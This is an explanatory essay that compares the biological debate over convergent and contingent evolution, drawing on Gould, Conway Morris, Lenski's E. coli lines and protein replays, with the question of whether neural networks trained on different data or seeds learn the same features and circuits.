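# Convergence or contingency: do neural networks trained on different data learn the same internal mechanisms?

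## The evolutionary debate and the question about neural networks

In evolutionary biology, convergence means that separate lineages arrive independently at the same outcome, and contingency means that an outcome depends on a history that could have gone otherwise. Dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs are an example of convergence, because they descend from different land animals and have nearly the same streamlined body. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, show contingency. Both live by digging grubs out of dead wood, but the bird uses its beak and the lemur uses a long finger. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, trace that difference to ancestry, because primates have no beaks and birds have no fingers. Biologists have argued for decades about which pattern dominates the history of life. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now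 face a similar question about whether networks that learn from different data develop the same internal mechanisms.

### Replaying the tape of life

The modern dispute dates from *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's book about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of fossils roughly 500 million years old. Many of the fossil animals seemed to him to have body plans with no living counterpart. He could find no trait that would have let a biologist of the time predict which animals would survive, and he concluded that the extinctions had worked like a lottery. One survivor was *Pikaia*, the earliest then known member of the chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates. If *Pikaia* had died out, there might be no vertebrates and so no people. Gould proposed a thought experiment in which we rewind the tape of life to some point in the past, erase everything that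 came after, and let it run again. He expected each replay to follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken".

The philosophers Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, restate this as a claim about frequencies. An outcome is radically contingent if it depends on events that would be absent from the vast majority of alternative histories, whether or not anyone could have predicted those events. For example, the rise of the mammals would have depended just as much on the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs if an observer had foreseen it.

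Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. His paper on predictability, *Evolution* (2010), describes a landscape that leaves evolution with "surprisingly few choices". He reasons, according to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* (2026), that life on Earth has a finite set of niches, each with a finite number of engineering solutions, so lineages repeatedly arrive at the same ones. His examples include flight, which evolved at least twice and possibly four times among the theropod dinosaurs, and the poisonous frogs of Madagascar, which resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics. Another is carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that combines carbon dioxide with water and has at least five independent origins. In the lecture abstract *Life's Solution* (2024), he predicts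 that this enzyme will turn up wherever carbon-based life exists.

Biologists often picture this debate in terms of an adaptive landscape. Distance on the landscape reflects how many mutations separate two genotypes, and height is a genotype's fitness in a given environment. Natural selection tends to push a population uphill. If the landscape has a single smooth peak, every population ends up on it. If it has many peaks, the one a population climbs depends on where it starts and which mutations happen to come first. Conway Morris in effect argues that the good peaks are few and that lineages can reach them from many directions. Gould thought living species were the lucky remnant of "a much larger set that could have functioned just as well" (quoted in Orgogozo, 2015, *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*).

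The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Gould granted that physical law constrains the general form of organisms, and he called the issue "one of scale, or level of focus". Powell and Mariscal think he would readily have accepted that large swimming animals become streamlined wherever they evolve, while denying that the details of their body plans would recur. They find his further claim, that the details are the interesting part, hard to defend. Much of the debate is therefore about which level of description matters, and arguments about neural networks can go wrong over the same question.

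### Two senses of contingency

Gould never formally defined contingency, and he described the replay in two ways that do not agree. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher of biology John Beatty compares a passage in which the tape restarts "from an identical starting point" with another in which we "alter any early event, ever so slightly" and watch the consequences spread. Blount and colleagues attach a separate meaning of contingency to each version. Replaying from identical starts tests for unpredictability, meaning that the same beginning can lead to different ends, while replaying from altered starts tests for causal dependence, meaning that a different history leads to a different end.

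Commentators disagree about whether Gould meant a replay from identical or altered starting conditions. Blount and colleagues read the quotations as leaning towards altered ones. Beatty argues for identical ones, because Gould's central thought experiment begins with the whole Burgess fauna alive and reruns the extinction. Deleting *Pikaia* at the outset would leave no way to ask whether it survived by luck. Following the philosopher Eric Desjardins, Blount and colleagues treat both meanings as aspects of path dependence, since differences can arise at the start or along the way. In a path-dependent system, several routes lead from one initial state to several possible outcomes, and each step changes the probabilities of the next.

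For experiments, though, it is useful to distinguish the two as chance and contingency. Chance is the variation among runs that start from the same point under the same conditions. Contingency is dependence on a particular history or condition that could have been different, and a claim of contingency is incomplete unless that history or condition is specified.

### Contingent on what?

Whether trees are convergent or contingent depends on the reference point. There are about three trillion trees, either because the descendants of one ancestral tree spread widely or because many different plants became trees independently. Each explanation is partly right. Tall, woody, long-lived plants with a trunk have evolved many times, on widely separated branches of the plant family tree. But all of them are vascular plants, which have internal tissue for conducting water and sugars, and the current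 scientific consensus is that this tissue evolved only once, about 420 to 430 million years ago. So trees are convergent among vascular plants, but their evolution was contingent on vascular tissue.

The answer also depends on how "tree" is defined. If a tree must thicken its trunk each year and lay down rings, tree ferns and palms don't count, and trees are contingent on a narrower group, the seed plants. A single origin is weak evidence of contingency by itself, because the first lineage to acquire a useful trait may have filled the niche and left no room for a second.

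Powell and Mariscal argue that an outcome is contingent only relative to a given initial set-up, and they use this point to criticise the habit of counting convergences. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but if ants are an accident of this planet's history, we can infer very little about other planets from those cases. *Anolis* lizards evolved the same specialised body types on separate Caribbean islands, which some biologists and philosophers have cited as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal reject this example because the lizards all began with nearly the same developmental system, which may have led them to the same results. They call repetition "Gouldian" when the inherited machinery behind it is itself radically contingent, and call the rest "true convergence".

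Whether two species have converged on a trait depends on how finely the trait is described as much as on where the species started. Several primates, including humans, see colour with three pigments, and so do some marsupials. McConwell and Currie note in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency* that this is convergence if one only counts pigments. But at least one of the marsupials, the dunnart, seems to use a different range of pigments from ours. The usual explanation for primates, that three-colour vision helps them find ripe fruit, also does not fit the quokka, a marsupial that eats grass and leaves. Orgogozo's review describes a clearer case, in 13 populations of stickleback fish with a reduced pelvis. Nine had lost DNA from the same short stretch that controls a gene called *Pitx1*, but each deletion began and ended at different points. These nine populations therefore match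 in the gene affected but not in the exact DNA letters lost. The other four had no deletion there.

### The same question about neural networks

A neural network is a set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers that turn an input into an output. A language model is a network that takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a model has to continue the phrase *The keys to the cabinet*. The correct next word is *are*, because the subject is *keys*, but a model could wrongly predict *is* by matching the verb to the nearer noun, *cabinet*.

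Training sets the model's weights. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct token more probable. The corpus is the data used for training. An English corpus contains many plural subjects followed by *are*, but a Chinese corpus has no such pattern because Chinese verbs do not change with their subject. The seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a training run, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data.

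When the trained model reads a phrase, it computes further numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next while the weights stay put. Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer every token position has a running vector of activations, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the vector before layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ is that layer's contribution. (Layers with attention heads, components that move information between positions, also take in the vectors at earlier tokens.)

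A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. For example, a language model might represent "the subject is plural" as a direction in the residual stream, whose activations would have a large component along that direction after *The keys to the cabinet* but not after *The key to the cabinet*. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. Here, an attention head might copy the information that the subject is plural from *keys* to the end of the phrase, where a later component uses it to raise the score for *are*.

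Researchers have three main tools for testing such an explanation. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, in this case to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If it succeeds on new sentences, the information is present in the activations, though the model may not be using it. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change behaviour. For example, researchers can add the plural direction while the model processes *The key to the cabinet* and check whether *are* becomes more likely than *is*. Ablation means removing or replacing a component or a direction. If *are* is then no longer more likely than *is* after *The keys to the cabinet*, the behaviour depended on that component or direction.

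Networks suit Gould's experiment far better than animals do, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat their training. In *Replaying the Tape of Life*, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers objects that if the laws of nature are deterministic, a replay from an identical start must give an identical result. This objection applies literally to networks, since the same seed, corpus and code give the same network, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. Experimenters therefore usually introduce variation by changing the seed, and differences between runs that share everything else measure chance. To test for contingency on the corpus, an experimenter changes the corpus and checks whether the resulting networks differ by more than networks trained on the same corpus from different seeds do.

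The *Anolis* problem also arises with neural networks. Developers often make several models by training one base model further on different data. Similarities among these models may be inherited from the base model rather than learned independently.

### The universality hypothesis

The universality hypothesis is the claim that independently trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Its best-known early statement is in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from a team at OpenAI on networks that classify images. The essay presents three claims as speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks".

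Most of the evidence for that last claim came from two kinds of unit. Each curve detector responds to a curved edge at a particular angle, and a family of them covers every angle. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps locate an object's boundary when the background is out of focus. Olah and colleagues found both in four different network designs. They had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on a different collection of photographs, Places365 instead of ImageNet.

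They called this evidence anecdotal and said that better evidence would establish what a feature responds to in each network, then show that the same pattern of weights links it to its neighbours. Finding neurons whose activity is correlated across two networks is not enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will fire on many of the same pictures. Neurons are also awkward to compare because a network can spread one feature over several of them. In InceptionV1, one of the four designs, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

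The evidence from 2020 was also narrower than the word "universality" suggests. Both collections consist of photographs of the ordinary world, so the recurring detectors may depend on training with photographs. Even the essay's example of an accepted universal, that first layers learn filters for oriented edges, is limited to networks trained on natural images. Later work on language models also left open whether mechanisms depend on the training corpus. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) compared models of different sizes at different points in training. It found that the algorithms and the types of component in a circuit tend to recur across model sizes, while the number of components grows with the model and can fluctuate considerably during training.

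The answer matters a good deal for interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs. Olah and colleagues imagine a world where every species had cells with entirely different organelles. Biologists there would focus on a few important species rather than study cells in general. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for those features in each new network. If it mostly fails, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allow for intermediate cases, where some findings carry over and others do not.

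### Levels at which two models can be the same

Two models can match in one respect and differ in another, so we need to specify the level at which we claim they are the same, just as we need to specify a condition when we claim that an outcome is contingent. Six levels cover most of what researchers measure.

| Level | Two models match if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | they give the same outputs for the same inputs | both prefer *are* |
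| Information present | a probe trained separately on each model can read off the same property | both sets of activations reveal whether the subject is plural |
| Geometry | their features stand in the same relations to one another, so that a simple map such as a rotation carries one set of activations onto the other | the plural direction makes the same angles with other grammatical directions in both |
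| Circuit | corresponding components carry out the same steps | in both, a head copies the subject's number forward and a later component raises the score of *are* |
| Location | those components sit at the same depth | the copying head sits halfway up both models |
| Weights | the individual numbers agree | every connection in the copying head has the same strength in both |

Agreement in behaviour is the easiest kind to observe, but it reveals the least about mechanism. When choosing between a singular and a plural verb, one model might identify the grammatical subject while another uses the first noun. Both would correctly choose a plural verb after *The keys to the cabinet*, but after *Near the windows the cat*, the first would choose a singular verb and the second a plural one. Similarly, Blount and colleagues report that bacterial populations that are equally fit in the medium where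 they evolved often differ in fitness in other media.

Two models can represent the same information with different geometry. A probe trained on one model will usually fail on the raw activations of another, because nothing in training forces the two to use the same axes. Sometimes rotating the activations fixes this, which shows that the models share the same geometry and differ only in their axes. In other cases, no simple map between the activations works.

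At the other extreme, a mismatch in weights means little. Shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights and leaves the computation exactly as it was. For a layer that computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately and $P$ is any reordering,

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x) = (W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x)$$

so a layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ equivalent orderings. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary for the same reason, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, but the layer itself is not. For models of different sizes one also has to decide whether location means the absolute layer or the fraction of the way up.

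*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes a similar list, borrowing the idea from neurophysiologists, who generalise about types of cell even though nervous systems are wired differently from one another. It adds a developmental axis, on which components correspond if they emerge similarly during training. One example, drawn from earlier studies, is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Induction heads in different models are similar in function, development, relations to other heads and, for the most part, relative position.

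Safety researchers care about these distinctions because they want to find the internal signature of a dangerous behaviour, such as deception, in one model and use it to detect or suppress that behaviour in others. Reusing a probe or steering direction this way requires the two models to match in geometry, or at least a workable translation between them, and similar behaviour does not guarantee either.

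## What replayed evolution in bacteria and proteins found

Gould thought nobody could ever replay the tape of life. Biologists have since done it on a small scale, mostly with microbes, which reproduce quickly and survive freezing. In the 51 such studies that Blount and colleagues surveyed, populations that adapted to the same conditions usually changed in similar ways, but they were less alike in individual traits than in overall fitness, and less alike still in their genes. To interpret such results, biologists had to work out how to separate chance from contingency, and researchers who compare neural networks face the same problem.

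### Twelve populations from one clone

The longest of these experiments began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium, where a small supply of glucose limits growth. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can revive them later. According to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, the populations have passed 70,000 generations. All twelve started identical and live under the same conditions, so the differences between them come from chance, mainly in which mutations arise and when.

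The populations have stayed similar in fitness, which researchers measure by having evolved bacteria compete with their ancestor. Over 50,000 generations, a typical population became about 70% fitter than the ancestor, while two typical populations differed by only a few percent, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*. All twelve also grow faster and have larger cells than the ancestor.

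Their DNA is less alike. Blount and colleagues report that beneficial mutations have accumulated in many of the same genes, but that two populations rarely have the same change in the DNA sequence. Half of the populations also evolved much higher mutation rates. Orgogozo describes a shorter but larger experiment, in which 115 populations of *E. coli* spent 2,000 generations at 42.2°C. All of them adapted to the heat. Together they had more than 1,000 mutations, most of which seemed to affect one of two molecular pathways. In both experiments, the populations converged on high fitness and to some extent on the genes or pathways behind it, but much less on the exact mutations.

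### Growth on citrate

After about 31,000 generations, one of Lenski's populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and its numbers rose several-fold. The medium contains plenty of citrate, added to bind iron, but *E. coli* normally cannot feed on it under these conditions. Microbiologists have used this inability to help define the species. Minnich and Hovde (2025) note in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no other population has evolved the ability in the roughly 20 years since.

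The ability to grow on citrate might have come from one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population had. To test these explanations, Blount and his co-workers revived frozen clones from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. If a single rare mutation were enough, the ability should have been about equally likely to reappear from any of the 16 points. It reappeared only in populations that started from generation 20,000 or later, so it was contingent on at least one mutation that the population had acquired by then.

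In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) asked why the ability to grow on citrate took so long to appear and why only one population has it. According to Blount and colleagues' summary of the results, citrate growth would have been slightly useful to the original ancestor. But early on, mutations that improved growth on glucose were so beneficial that a rare citrate user could not compete, and those mutations also made citrate growth a disadvantage. Further mutations between generations 10,000 and 29,000 made it slightly useful again. By then the big improvements on glucose had stopped, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, found that key mutations in one gene, *gltA*, occurred both before and after the population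 gained the ability.

This contingency holds under the conditions of Lenski's experiment, but not for *E. coli* in general. Other researchers have since isolated new strains that can use citrate, although they had to select intensely for that one trait over a long period.

The citrate story also shows how chance can turn into contingency. The twelve populations began identical, but chance gave each one different early mutations, which then changed which later mutations would be useful. Karkare, Lai and colleagues (2021) found a less dramatic and probably more typical case in *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*. They studied 24 populations of *E. coli* that had evolved for 8,000 generations on lactose, which in some populations alternated with glucose. In 16 populations, mutations that disable a gene called *lacI* had spread. This gene keeps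 the lactose-digesting genes switched off, so losing it lets bacteria start digesting lactose sooner. The other eight populations had no detectable *lacI* mutations, even though such mutations arise often and gave the ancestor a large benefit.

Bad luck could not explain why eight populations lacked the *lacI* mutation. The mutation took over in 91.5% of simulated populations, even though these were hundreds of times smaller than the real ones. So the team inserted the mutation into bacteria from the eight populations. It gave them no benefit, and on average it lowered their fitness on lactose by 7%. These bacteria had already evolved another way to start growing quickly. They were just as fit as the populations with the mutation but relied on a different mechanism, and a key part of one mechanism was useless or harmful when combined with the other.

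### Different histories followed by a shared environment

Lenski's populations all had the same food throughout. Michael Travisano, Lenski and their colleagues tested whether the effects of history survive a change of environment. They took one clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. Travisano reports in his dissertation that the twelve had improved on glucose to a strikingly similar degree but varied in how well they grew on other nutrients, including the sugar maltose. The team founded three new populations from each clone and grew them for 1,000 generations in the same medium, with maltose replacing glucose. Fitness on maltose varied greatly at the start and then quickly converged, so adaptation to the new food largely erased the effects of history on fitness here. Blount and colleagues report that in several later experiments of this type, fitness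 converged while genetic differences often remained.

The histories in Travisano's experiment were short and differed only by chance, because all twelve populations had lived on glucose. In *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016) deliberately gave populations different histories. They kept four populations of *E. coli* in each of four environments, with acetate, glycerol, gluconate or glucose as the main food. After 1,000 generations, they moved all 16 to a single new environment for another 1,000.

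This time the first environment still affected fitness at the end. Populations that had lived on acetate improved the most and finished fitter than those that had lived on gluconate or glucose. Starting fitness cannot fully explain the difference, because the acetate and gluconate populations were about equally fit when they entered the new environment. The researchers could not detect any effect of the first environment on which genes mutated in the second. This reverses the usual pattern, in which fitness converges and genes differ. But the researchers found only 31 new mutations in the second phase, and only five genes or groups of genes had mutated in more than one clone, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of history on the genes.

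How far back the histories diverged also matters. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, started with four strains of *E. coli* from the wild, which had been diverging for much longer than any laboratory populations. They made three more versions of each strain, each with one known mutation added, which gave 16 starting points. Three populations from each starting point then evolved in each of four environments, 192 in total. After 2,000 generations, the original strain still had a significant effect on fitness, while chance differences between replicates were generally too small to detect. Among versions of the same strain, those that started fitter usually improved less. This pattern did not hold between strains, so the researchers could not predict the effects of deeper history from initial fitness.

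### Six proteins with different ancestors

Smith's team measured only fitness, but Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) used a similar design to examine the mutations themselves in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*. They studied the BCL-2 family of proteins, which help control whether a cell self-destructs. Some members bind two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, while others bind only BID. The researchers inferred the sequences of long-extinct members from those of present-day members, then made the proteins in the laboratory.

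They started with two present-day human proteins and four reconstructed ancestors. Three of these bound both BID and NOXA, and the team selected them to stop binding NOXA while still binding BID. The other three bound only BID, and the team selected them to bind NOXA as well. Each protein's gene sat inside a virus that could multiply well only if the protein bound as required. The team ran four replicates from each starting protein, 24 runs in all, and each run lasted four days, or about 100 rounds of viral reproduction.

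Every run reached the target binding, but the changes that got it there were almost all different. The researchers found 100 new amino-acid states (each a new amino acid at a particular position in the protein) that reached a frequency above 5%. Of these, 73 appeared in a single run, and only four appeared in more than one replicate from more than one starting protein. On average, two runs from the same starting protein differed in 78% of the states they had acquired, compared with 92% for two runs from different starting proteins selected for the same binding.

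The gap between 78% and 92% makes contingency look like a small addition to chance, but there was little room for the second number to be larger. Xie and colleagues therefore also used a measure based on genetic variance, the probability that two randomly drawn copies of the gene differ at a site. They calculated it within a single run ($V_r$), among replicates from the same start ($V_g$), and among replicates from different starts ($V_t$). The effects of chance and contingency then multiply:

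$$\frac{V_t}{V_r}=\underbrace{\frac{V_g}{V_r}}_{\text{chance}}\times\underbrace{\frac{V_t}{V_g}}_{\text{contingency}}$$

On average, chance increased the variance by 30% and contingency increased it by 80%. The effect of contingency grew with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins, while the effect of chance stayed about the same. Between the most distant lineages, contingency had about three times the effect of chance.

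Chance mattered because each protein had several ways to reach the target. For example, all four runs that started from the human protein MCL-1 acquired the same important mutation, but it worked only alongside other mutations, which differed from run to run. Contingency mattered because a solution for one protein seldom worked in another. When the researchers moved sets of successful mutations into other starting proteins, 11 of 12 transfers failed. The one that worked was between the two most similar proteins.

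There was some order in where the mutations occurred. Every site that mutated in more than one replicate either touched the partner directly or was in a part of the protein that did. *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild* (Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) explains why such mixtures of convergence and contingency are common. A trait that only one specific mutation can produce will evolve rarely but with the same genetic basis each time, whereas a trait that many mutations can produce will evolve often and with a different basis each time. Growth on citrate resembles the first case, and the new binding behaviour in Xie's proteins resembles the second.

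Proteins that behaved identically could still evolve differently afterwards. Xie and colleagues took two evolved versions of human BCL-2 that had come to bind both partners, as human MCL-1 does. They then selected all three proteins to bind NOXA alone, which no member of the family is known to have done. MCL-1 easily evolved to do so, but the viruses carrying the two BCL-2 versions died out.

### Why several starts and several replicates are necessary

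Necessity, in these experiments, would mean the same outcome in every replicate from every start. Xie and colleagues explain how an experiment's design limits what it can reveal. A single run from a single start reveals nothing, because there is no other run to compare it with. Several runs from one start can reveal chance, but not contingency on the start, because they all share it. One run from each of several starts can suggest necessity if all the outcomes agree. If they disagree, the experimenter cannot tell whether the starts mattered or the runs would have differed anyway.

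An experiment can separate chance, contingency and necessity only if it includes several runs from each of several starting points. Differences among runs from the same starting point measure chance, and any extra difference between runs from different starting points measures contingency. If neither kind of difference appears, the outcome was necessary, at least across the starting points tested. Lenski's original experiment has one starting point and twelve runs. The citrate replays added more starting points by restarting from earlier points in one population's history, and Travisano's experiment had twelve starting points with three runs each.

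### The same designs as training runs

Each of these designs has a counterpart in neural network training. Developers usually train a language model first on a large general corpus (pretraining) and then, in shorter stages, on narrower data (fine-tuning). They also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which serve the same purpose as Lenski's frozen samples.

| Experiment in biology | Counterpart in training | What it can reveal |
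|---|---|---|
| Identical populations in one environment (Lenski) | same corpus and code, new seeds | how much models differ by chance |
| Different histories, then one environment (Travisano, Plucain) | different pretraining, then the same fine-tuning, with several seeds for each | whether effects of the first corpus survive the second |
| Replays from frozen samples (citrate) | restarts from several checkpoints, with the remaining data in a new order | when in training an outcome became likely |
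| Wild species in similar habitats | models from different laboratories | whether likeness survives many differences at once |

Retraining a network with a new seed is not an exact counterpart to Lenski's experiment, because his populations began as copies of one clone, whereas a new seed usually changes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Restarting from one checkpoint with a new data order is a closer match, since every run then begins with the same weights. Experimenters can also vary the starting weights and the data order separately to see which matters more.

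Models from different laboratories are the easiest to obtain, but they are the hardest to interpret because they differ in corpus, size, design and seed all at once, and there is often only one model of each kind. If they agree, the similarity holds despite all those differences, but if they don't, nobody can tell which difference caused the disagreement.

Suppose we apply the full design to six models, training three on encyclopedia articles and three on film subtitles, each with its own seed. We give all six the same test sentences and score how alike each pair's activations are, from 0 to 1. Of the 15 pairs, six share a corpus and nine do not. The table shows four possible results, using invented numbers.

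| Invented result | Average score, same corpus | Average score, different corpora | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.65 | mostly chance |
| B | 0.98 | 0.65 | mostly contingency on the corpus |
| C | 0.80 | 0.65 | both |
| D | 0.98 | 0.97 | close to necessity, for these two corpora |

The score between corpora is 0.65 in cases A, B and C. An experimenter who trained only one model on each corpus might conclude from this score that the corpus changes what models learn. In case A that would be wrong, because models trained on the same corpus differ just as much. In case C, changing only the seed lowers the score to 0.20 below a perfect match, and changing the corpus too lowers it by another 0.15.

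Three models per corpus may still be too few. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, so if the corpus made no difference, the real division by corpus would still give the largest gap one time in ten. With four models per corpus there are 35 divisions, and the chance drops to about 3%. The nine scores between corpora provide less evidence than nine independent scores would, because they all come from the same six models.

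The scores also need a baseline. If untrained networks of the same design already scored 0.60 on these sentences, a score of 0.65 between corpora would mean training had added very little similarity. The comparison also applies only to the level that the score measures. The same six models could fall under case D in their behaviour and case A in their circuits, much as Xie's proteins all reached the target binding through different mutations.

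### Where the analogy fails

In Travisano's experiment, history and environment are easy to tell apart because the bacteria evolved first in glucose and then in maltose. A training corpus can be either. During pretraining it acts as the environment, because it determines which predictions are correct and therefore which weight changes are improvements. Once the model is fine-tuned on other data, the pretraining corpus becomes part of its history.

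Two models with different pretraining are like populations in different environments, so even a firm believer in convergence would expect them to differ. A model trained only on Chinese doesn't need a circuit that matches English verbs to their subjects. The absence of that circuit is contingent on the corpus in the sense used here, but it has little to do with Gould's idea that the same problem could have had another solution. To test that idea, experimenters can study a task that both corpora require, such as continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text, or copy Plucain's design and give models with different pretraining the same fine-tuning. For the same reason, similarity between models trained on different corpora is more impressive than the usual biological convergence, in which separate lineages face similar conditions.

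Experimenters can also miss differences between environments that look alike. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* compared gene activity in ten lineages of fish that had colonised springs full of toxic hydrogen sulfide. The degree of convergence depended on how similar the springs were in temperature, water chemistry and local climate. Relatedness made no detectable difference, although Blount and colleagues see a trend across many species for close relatives to adapt in more similar ways. Differences between the fish that looked like accidents of ancestry were at least partly responses to different habitats. Two corpora labelled "English web text" could likewise differ in topic, style or the amount of repeated material, and those differences might explain a mismatch between networks that looks like chance.

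Evolution also differs from training in how changes arise. Mutations occur whether or not they are useful, and selection then acts on a population of variants, whereas each training step is meant to improve a single network. Training might therefore leave less to chance than evolution does, but only repeated runs can show how much. We therefore can't use the percentages from bacteria and proteins to predict what we will find in networks.

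The last problem is that language models are often less independent than Lenski's populations, which live in separate flasks. Two laboratories that collect text from the web will collect many of the same pages, even if neither has seen the other's corpus. Some developers also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The second model may then resemble the first because it learned to imitate it.

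Orgogozo's review explains that pea aphids, gall midges and spider mites can all make carotenoid pigments because each group acquired the genes from a fungus. They did so on separate occasions, but the stretch of DNA involved was closely related in all three cases, so the groups did not evolve the genes independently. This is a close parallel to distillation between models. Anyone claiming that models converged therefore has to rule out copying as well as shared ancestry, such as fine-tuning from one base model.

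### Not all convergence is equally good evidence

Even independent outcomes may be poor evidence of what would happen under other conditions. Powell and Mariscal complain that advocates of convergence lump very different cases together and treat the number of cases as evidence, as with the many origins of ant mimicry.

Powell and Mariscal propose to judge each case of convergence by three properties: specificity (how many details match), independence (how little inherited machinery the lineages share), and scope (how common the necessary conditions are). Streamlined bodies in water have wide scope but low specificity. Eyes that form images do well on all three, because camera-type eyes share detailed structures, they evolved in very distant groups of animals, and light is available almost everywhere.

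The eye also shows how hard it is to judge independence. All known animal eyes depend on some of the same genes during development, including *Pax-6*, so one could argue that they did not evolve independently. Powell and Mariscal reply that *Pax-6* starts the development of an eye but does not determine the features that make camera eyes alike. They argue that shared machinery counts against independence only if it causes the specific likeness in question, because related organisms always share some machinery.

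The same test works for neural networks. Similarities between transformer language models can still count as convergence, unless the transformer design itself produces them. Experimenters can check by looking for the same feature in untrained transformers or in trained networks of another design. Convergence may also be limited to models trained on similar data. For example, a feature for closing brackets that appears in a hundred models trained on computer code may depend entirely on the presence of code in the corpus.

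Powell and Mariscal also argue that a loose resemblance between very different lineages can be better evidence than a close resemblance between relatives. For networks, the number of models that match matters less than the number of independent ways they came to match. A very high similarity score between two models trained on mostly the same data could be weaker evidence for the universality hypothesis than a moderate score between models that share neither data nor design.

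## Networks trained on the same data from different random seeds

When only the seed changes, how much two networks differ depends heavily on what one compares. Language models retrained from a different seed share a few per cent of their individual neurons. Tiny networks trained on arithmetic repeatedly learn the same kind of circuit, though rarely exactly the same one. These differences are the baseline for judging any claim that a different corpus produced a different mechanism.

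### Individual neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that other researchers had retrained on the same data from different starting weights. They recorded how strongly each neuron in all five models fired on each of the same 100 million tokens. For every neuron in the first model, they found the neuron in each of the other four models whose activity correlated best with it.

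The best match among tens of thousands of candidates will look fairly good by luck. As a baseline, the team therefore mixed the neurons within each layer of the other model at random, so that every new "neuron" was a blend of the old ones, and repeated the search. They subtracted the best correlation with a blend, $\bar\rho$, from the best correlation with a real neuron, $\rho$, and averaged over the four comparison models:

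$$\text{excess}_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, met this threshold. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, an open model built for research, and 4.2% in the small GPT-2. They acknowledge that there is no principled reason to choose 0.5 as the threshold.

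If a neuron had a close counterpart in one of the other four models, it usually had one in all of them, at a similar depth, so the few universal neurons are not accidental matches between one pair of models. The most common kind responds to a single word or part of a word. Others respond to a particular letter (18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron), to the token after a comma, to position in the text, to plurals or negation, or to a topic such as medicine.

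Some universal neurons are easier to understand by their effects. Some of these raise or lower the probability of a whole set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. One neuron in the last layer makes the model less confident while leaving its ranking of possible next tokens mostly unchanged. Others effectively switch off an attention head by directing its attention to the first token of the text, from which the head copies almost nothing.

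Although nearly all the individual neurons differed across seeds, the five medium-sized models had similar types of neurons in similar layers. Neurons that promote a set of tokens become common from about the middle layer, and neurons that suppress a set of tokens outnumber them in the very last layers. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

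Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined five small GPT-2 models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training to see when universal neurons appear. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% to 5.6% and then 5.7%, and more than 80% of those universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next. Most of the matching had therefore happened before the first checkpoint, so we can't tell from these checkpoints how early it began. The shares also depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At the last checkpoint, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, and 2.4% passed 0.6.

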